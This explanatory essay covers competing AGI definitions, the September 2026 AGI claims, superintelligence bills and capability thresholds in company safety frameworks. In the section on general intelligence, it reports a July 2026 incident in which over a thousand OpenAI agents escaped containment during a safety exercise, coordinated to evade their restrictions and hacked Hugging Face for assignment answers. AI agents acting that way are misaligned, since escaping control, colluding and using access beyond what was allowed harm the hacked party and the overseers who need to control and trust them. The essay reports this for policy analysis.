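# Monitoring Dangerous AI Capabilities Without Agreeing on What Counts as General Intelligence

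## Why there is no agreed test for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested label for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies have made it their goal, and in September 2026 two prominent executives declared that it had arrived. Researchers have not agreed on a test that could show whether the executives were right. Governments and developers cannot wait for that agreement before deciding when an AI system needs closer monitoring or stronger safeguards.

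Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997 for systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). At first it was the label of a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of their field thought the idea foolish. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has since shifted, and that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, while by others essential faculties are still missing.

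### Basic vocabulary

A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. People normally use it as part of a larger system, in which other software, which engineers call a harness, gives the model instructions, tools and some form of memory. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time.

A capability is something a model can do. Burnell and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a "critical" level for computer intrusion. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, explains this level as the potential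 to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures performance on its own tasks, so any conclusion about general intelligence also requires linking those tasks to a definition of it.

### Three definitions and what each would measure

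OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this as one of several definitions in circulation. To apply it, an assessor would need a list of paid work, a way to weight that work by value, and a comparison between the system and the people who now do it. The assessor would also have to check how much human direction the system needs. The definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or how cheap or reliable the system must be. Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on a more precise measure, $100 billion in profit, but profit is a poor guide to generality because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

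*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system has general intelligence with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging AGI", roughly the level of an unskilled person, where the scheme placed the chatbots of about 2024. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, counts as Virtuoso but narrow.

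According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this grid has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five. The levels also lacked a set of tests, which was a more practical problem. In a follow-up to the 2023 scheme, Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure that divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report where the system falls in the human range on every faculty. This compares systems with adults in general instead of skilled adults, which lowers the standard. The procedure is still largely a plan, because Burnell and colleagues find existing benchmarks insufficient,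 with large gaps in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from statistical studies of intelligence tests. The method adapts tests that psychologists give to people and divides 100 points equally among ten broad abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each broad ability is divided into smaller ones. For example, the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning include four for induction, two each for deduction and understanding other minds, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback.

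| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

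The total score more than doubled between the two OpenAI models, but neither earned a point for storing new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading the total alone. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

### One model, three verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores that vary widely across benchmarks: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work.

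The mathematics score matters little under the charter, because few people are paid to solve such problems. The professional scores are more relevant. The AutomationBench result is the best in OpenAI's table, but it is still less than half of the available marks. None of these figures compares Astra with the people who do the work, so the claim that it outperforms them at most valuable work is unproven. A low score on a deliberately hard test does not refute that claim.

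Astra fares better under the levels. If the chatbots of 2024 were Emerging AGI, Astra is at least that, but it is unclear whether it has reached Competent. Excellent results in mathematics cannot settle this, because the general rating depends on a minimum standard across most tasks. In one direct comparison with people, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of game levels. But the roughly 500 people tested were members of the public who were not selected for skill, and the scheme's 50th percentile refers to skilled adults. It is plausible that Astra is Competent, but nobody has collected the data that would confirm it.

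For the third definition, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both older than Astra. Under the same scoring, if Astra got full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, it would reach 90% and fall short of AGI. That zero is debatable, because in OpenAI's coding tool Astra can keep notes when its working context is full and can search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar devices "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a missing ability, and would probably not accept notes as a substitute for learning. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, so the notes could count under their approach.

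Astra is thus unproven as AGI under the charter, already a low grade of AGI under the levels, and probably not AGI under the human-cognition score. Better benchmark results would narrow some of these differences, but no result can settle the dispute about the notes, which is over what should count as memory.

### The declarations of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had been more tentative earlier in the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when reporters pressed him on whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that Astra, the model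 before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold", though he personally thought "we're there". Reporters described the company's position differently. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI.

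Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a blunter claim on 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he posted, crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more of the processors that AI models run on. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot (2026) counted Huang's post as his second such announcement of the year; he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Their statements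 are good evidence of what two well-informed people with commercial interests believe, but they carry little weight as measurements.

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has published the most striking test result but does not claim that it demonstrates artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under two different test set-ups and calls the model a step change, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the world outside them. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to show a limit,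 would not be proof of AGI. This restraint is persuasive, partly because an organisation that designs AGI tests has a strong incentive to make the most of its own results.

### Why the disagreement lasts

People want the label for different purposes, so they weight its criteria differently. The charter focuses on economic effect and autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised economic know-how and physical skill because they want to measure a mind. ARC Prize puts efficient learning first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas considers breadth enough. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, since users can then make an open-ended range of requests. Bach answers that a truly intelligent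 system should not have to take in the whole internet in order to learn.

Economic interests also contribute to the disagreement. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. That is a fair warning about announcements from companies with products to sell, but it applies less well to academic scoring schemes, because the academics who design them have no obvious reason to declare success early.

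The other difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". In people, abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an employer or teacher can infer a good deal about the rest from one test score. A model can solve research mathematics problems yet fail at something a child finds easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes these failures as local and hard to predict, since a small change in the wording or format of a request can turn success into failure. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the pattern to missing abilities such as metacognition and cognitive flexibility, and warns that people's intuitions about how performance carries over between tasks are badly wrong for these systems.

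When a system's abilities are uneven, its overall score depends heavily on the formula used to combine them. The Hendrycks score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that considers how well the abilities hold together. Simply replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would make the total zero if any score were zero. GPT-5 has a zero, so its total would fall from 57% to 0% with no change in what it can do.

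More testing of the kind Burnell and colleagues propose could settle much of how a system compares with people on each faculty, but it would not establish which faculties are essential. One expert Information Age interviewed after Astra's release expects there will never be a single test, because of the "general" in the name.

### What should trigger scrutiny instead

OpenAI acted on Astra without settling the label. According to Fried, the company slowed the release to add safety testing once it had determined that the model's hacking ability could reach the critical level, and it then kept the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate the two matters. They list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" among the kinds of system that may arrive before AGI or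 after it. A government that waited for a verdict on AGI could therefore act too late. But if the label is not the trigger, something else has to be, and there are five main answers to what should prompt closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards:

- A stated level of general intelligence should be the trigger after all, because broad ability may bring dangers that nobody has thought to list.
- The trigger should be a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of one dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons.
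- Regulators should use a proxy threshold, set on something easy to measure, such as the amount of computation that goes into training a model.
- Decisions should start from a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm, whatever capability causes it.
- Authorities should watch what happens when people use these systems, and respond to incidents and patterns of misuse.

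## The case for acting on a general level of intelligence

Politicians and campaigners who want a general label to trigger action mostly choose superintelligence over AGI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes superintelligence as AI that is "smarter than humans across the board". *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) quotes this definition and treats it as a threshold that no current system has reached. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted their call in a draft bill in March, and in September Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed his own ban.

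### Why breadth might matter more than any one skill

Most ways of doing catastrophic harm take several skills. A group that wanted to cripple a country's power grid would have to find flaws in its software, learn how engineers run it, raise money and stay hidden for months. If the group had a model that was expert at only one of these tasks, it would still need people for the others, and people make mistakes, change their minds or go to the police. A system that could do all of the tasks adequately, without supervision, would remove that need, but an evaluator who tested each ability separately might find none of them alarming and clear the system.

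Supporters of a ban often express this as a worry about control. Sanders asked whether people really want a system that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Several other employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Their support is evidence that some people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that breadth is the right thing to measure.

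A list of capabilities can also leave out the one that matters because, as Bello points out, testers find only what they know to look for. An incident that became public in July 2026 gives this worry some support. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to an assignment. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A test of hacking ability could have given warning of the break-in, but it probably would not have revealed that a thousand agents would find one another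 and agree to disregard their instructions. A superintelligence trigger would have missed this too, since nobody had classed those agents as superintelligent. The incident is therefore better evidence that lists are incomplete than that a general label would fill the gaps.

The political argument is simpler. Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to "ban AI systems too powerful to control", and a voter can understand that without knowing any biology or computer security. A single threshold may also be easier to copy from one country to another. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, against "artificial superintelligence systems". Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But governments have not settled on this approach.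 Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording implies more than one threshold, and Bello objects that the states have not yet agreed on what the thresholds are.

A general trigger could still come too late, because a system may be able to help cause a pandemic long before it surpasses people at everything. The argument also depends on danger growing with general ability, which is an empirical question. Three recent attempts to use a general label show how its users have handled the problem of defining it.

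### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Their summary from that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

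The first part of this definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, since a system that only equalled people would qualify. If it had been law, Astra's legality would have depended on the dispute that Brockman's "AGI era" remark stirred up that day.

The version the two men introduced on 23 September has a narrower test. A system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is closer to what Bengio means, though "most" is still less demanding than "across the board".

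To apply the word "most", an assessor has to count tasks. Suppose one assessor lists 100 cognitive tasks and finds that a model beats people at 60 of them. A second assessor adds 30 tasks that depend on remembering new experience over several weeks, and the model loses at all 30. It now beats people at only 60 of 130 tasks, or 46%, so it goes from illegal to legal. The other half of the definition, whether a system could disempower humanity, doesn't require counting, but nobody can test it directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning.

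The bill has a second ban that deals with lesser abilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its text, under which a "precursor" is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and this would apply to use inside a company as well as to public release. Reason describes the first two traits below, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the other three:

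- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to improve someone's chance of success
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The list largely reduces the label to specific capabilities. Weapons design and hacking are dangerous whether or not they lead to superintelligence, and a regulator could restrict both without using the word. The label remains the reason for the list, and it might also have some legal effect if a court read "could lead to" as covering traits the sponsors had not anticipated. That reading would address the complaint that lists leave things out, but it would create a crime whose limits nobody could state in advance. The penalties include up to 20 years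 in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

The list is also unfinished as a set of capability thresholds because, apart from the word "greatly", these accounts don't specify levels for the traits. Even a chatbot that bluffs in a card game has deceived a human, and even a good chemistry textbook gives a weapons designer some help. Unless the accounts state how much help counts as "uplift", and compared with what baseline, the term could cover almost any competent model or almost none.

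The sponsors have said that today's models can hack past restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, concludes that it would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. That inference is sound because it rests on the sponsors' own description. Some supporters would accept this result because they want to stop the race now. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and it would leave many simpler systems alone, but it would ban today's frontier models in order to prevent a future one.

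Stan reports that the bill's temporary pause would start at once for systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations, and would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors used a number that engineers can calculate, rather than the label or the list, so that the pause could start on a known day.

Even people who favour strong regulation disagree about the ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is open to a pause of several years and wants a federal AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban that covers only one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". By November, Casar was also promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds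 better AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, is sceptical of predictions of an intelligence explosion, but considers fully autonomous self-improvement a more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence, computing power or a limit on harm.

A sponsor of the ban and a sceptic both prefer one specific process, recursive self-improvement, but that also needs a definition. The September bill uses the term once and does not define it, according to Reason.

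### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong financial reason to make a general label work. Under the agreement they made after Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, reaching AGI would affect which technology Microsoft could use, for how long, and how the two companies shared revenue. Huxiu's essay *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (roughly, "In fact, AGI won't arrive the way we imagine", 2026) recounts the history of the clause. OpenAI defined AGI broadly, as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and the difficult question was who would decide that a system had met that definition.

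On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI would count only if an independent panel of experts confirmed it. OpenAI would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its licence for OpenAI's models and products would continue until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

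The two companies therefore had opposite financial interests in the verdict, which is a good reason to ask outsiders. But a panel of experts would still have had to fill the gaps in OpenAI's definition, and one company or the other would have lost money as a result.

In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the procedure had not changed. On 27 April they replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive, while OpenAI's revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" about four months later did not affect those payments. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel.

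Huxiu takes the new contract as a sign that the industry's largest companies have given up waiting for an AGI event. That is plausible, but companies renegotiate for many reasons. The panel also seems never to have had a case to decide, so nobody knows whether it could have reached a credible verdict. Even so, the two companies could write any definition they liked, and they chose fixed dates instead. A legislature writing a definition would have to satisfy many more interested parties.

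A regulator cannot simply copy their solution. Fixed dates gave both companies the certainty about income and access that they needed from the contract. A safety rule that took effect in 2030 would come too late if a dangerous system arrived in 2028, and would be needlessly strict if none had arrived by 2035.

### When "super intelligence" means all AI

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 weakens the label in a different way. In the clause Bello quotes, it defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'", so the term covers both spam filters and Astra. Trump gave his reason a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to Roll Call.

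Superintelligence usually refers to systems that do not yet exist, so a government could respond when they arrive. The order uses the term for all AI, which has existed for decades. A rule that applied to all "super intelligence" would therefore cover every AI system from the start, and no later advance could trigger it. Bello likewise objects that a word covering every AI system cannot mark the point at which more capable ones need closer checks.

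The direct legal damage is small. A statute can define its own terms, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, and an executive order does not stop Congress from using the word in the older sense. The greater harm is to public understanding, which was one of the main reasons to use the label. On 22 September Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. The next day Sanders and Casar proposed long prison sentences for building it. A listener could reasonably have thought all three meant the same thing.

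The change of vocabulary has also reached international negotiations. Washington has been pressing its partners to adopt "super intelligence", according to Bello, but on 17 October a chair's statement from the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead. If governments cannot agree on a name for AI, a treaty banning superintelligence would need a careful definition before anyone could sign it, which would remove much of the advantage of a simple line.

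### Clear from afar, vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a concept can be clear from a distance and vague close up without being incoherent. If so, these cases don't show that general labels are useless. From a distance, people can agree that a 1990s chess program is not AGI and that a machine better than everyone at every mental task would be. As real systems get closer to AGI, abilities that people had expected to arrive together arrive separately, and the boundary blurs. The cases far from the boundary remain clear, just as day and night are different even though nobody can name the minute when dusk begins.

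Irving's argument is a good answer to the claim that the labels are meaningless. Bello writes, "A threshold no one can measure is a meaningless concept." That is too strong, because people could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers. Irving's argument also gives governments a reason to plan early, because it is easier to agree on what to do about a threshold while everyone can see that it is still ahead.

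A general level of intelligence is less helpful to a regulator who needs a date. Lawmakers often replace a vague concept with a precise threshold, but this works only if people agree on how to order the cases. Maturity has no exact beginning, so the law uses an 18th birthday, which works because age only increases and anyone can check it. General ability has no such scale. Two assessors can accept every test score for two models and still disagree about which is more intelligent, if one cares more about memory and the other about mathematics.

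Irving's argument is more useful for superintelligence than for AGI at the end of 2026. Astra is already in the range where the term "AGI" is vague, as the different verdicts on it show. Superintelligence in Bengio's sense still looks distant enough to be clear, and even Brockman and Huang claimed only AGI in September. But Bengio and his co-authors warn, in a paper that Bello cites, that companies will first use systems that automate AI research internally, where outsiders may not see them. A government that watched only public models could therefore think superintelligence was far off after a company had already built it.

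How much vagueness a regulator can accept depends on what the trigger sets off. If crossing a threshold can send someone to prison, developers need to know beforehand where it is. The trigger for a meeting of governments can be much less precise, because officials could call one when several credible assessors thought a system might be close to the threshold, and a false alarm would do little harm. A general label could work for that purpose. It could also give a regulator grounds to order tests for dangers missing from its list, while criminal penalties depend on something narrower.

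## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

Most large AI developers that have published a trigger for stronger safeguards use a capability threshold, which is narrower than a level of general intelligence. The central argument for such thresholds is that a model can be dangerous in one domain whether or not it is "general". A model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it could not learn from experience or run a business. Assessors can therefore define the danger directly, without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

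Thresholds on specific capabilities also help developers choose safeguards. If a model could help a novice produce a known pathogen, its developer can block certain requests, check who is using the model, and guard its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because a thief who had the weights could strip out the safeguards. A developer who learned only that the model was AGI wouldn't know what to do next. The relevant experts are also easier to identify. Biologists may disagree about a weapons threshold, but they don't first have to agree on what intelligence is.

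OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, reports that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not need a definition of AGI to make this judgment, though it was assessing its own product, largely with its own tests.

### From a research proposal to company policy

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them harmfully, and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. In the same year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links capability thresholds to safeguards.

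Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

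### Choosing which capabilities to track

A developer first has to decide which capabilities deserve a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
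- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI tracks three areas under these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In the 2025 version it removed persuasion, which it now handles through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

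Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the list practical, since nobody can enforce a threshold they can't check. But it also allows OpenAI to leave out even a large danger because it is hard to test. The research list reduces this problem, because OpenAI can promote a topic once it has a better threat model or better tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more inclusive and sets a threshold, which it labels exploratory, for harmful manipulation.

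### How a threshold is built

A complete threshold has seven parts: a threat model, an actor, a baseline, a degree of help, a measurable indicator, a safety margin and a required response. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a useful example because its footnotes give details that other companies leave open. It appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

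A threat model is an account of how a model's help could plausibly lead to severe harm. In Anthropic's account, a capable team wants to develop a new weapon but lacks one of the few specialists who could make the project work, and an AI model takes that specialist's place. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The company assumes that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier". If the main obstacle were materials or practical skill, a model could replace the specialist without making a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic partly guards against this by asking whether the team could complete the whole project with the model's help, rather than only the design. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that physical obstacles and hands-on skill still limit biological attacks, but that specialised software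 and laboratory automation are weakening those limits.

The threshold also has to state who receives the help, because a model could help beginners a great deal without helping a well-funded team of experts. Anthropic's example of a recipient is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic has a separate threshold for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might make or obtain weapons of a known kind.

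Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, and Anthropic uses a world in which the team has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because small improvements add up. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success with the models of 2023, and each of the next five generations adds three percentage points. An assessor who compares each generation with the previous one finds a rise of only three points each time, but comparing the fifth generation with the 2023 models shows a rise from 2% to 17%.

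The degree of help is harder to specify. Until May 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that in April the company conceded that "many models already" did so on a literal reading, but said this reading did not match the risk it was worried about. The revised threshold is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world leaders in the field (a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number).

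This test is much harder to meet, because a good reference library significantly helps a researcher but rarely replaces one. In the same revision, Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. That makes the threshold easier to cross, and it is not obvious which change matters more.

Next, evaluators need a measurable indicator of whether a model has crossed the threshold. They can't simply give a team the model and see whether it builds the weapon. Anthropic does not name a test for this threshold and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model has crossed it. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

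OpenAI gives outsiders a more specific account of its procedure. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. It can then commission "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the capability. The final step is still a judgement, because an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all of this evidence rather than relying on a test score alone.

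A developer also needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests and evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic originally planned for a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold. It dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off if a model might reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment, and can adjust them if progress speeds up. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

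If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, the required response is for Anthropic to extend its existing protections, or stronger ones, to a wider set of uses. These protections include programs that screen requests and answers, limits on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. The company will also study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments.

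Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded groups are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by getting around its safeguards or stealing its model weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level four on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. It does not promise to reach that standard alone, because if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. This argument is serious and explains why Anthropic gave up its original unilateral commitment in February 2026, but it also means that crossing the threshold commits the company to less than it believes the danger requires.

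### Biological thresholds at three companies

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 but kept version 3.0's wording for its main biological and cyber thresholds. OpenAI's published framework is still version 2, from April 2025. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The table compares the current thresholds.

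| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Help or outcome required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with basic technical training | None stated | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with scientific support | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a scarce specialist |
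| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | None stated | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |

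Anterola and colleagues think that the thresholds for less skilled actors (Anthropic's for known weapons, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level 1) describe broadly the same situation. But they warn that only the wording is similar, since "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" could each correspond to a different result on the same test. Whether two assessors can agree that a threshold has been crossed depends partly on these words.

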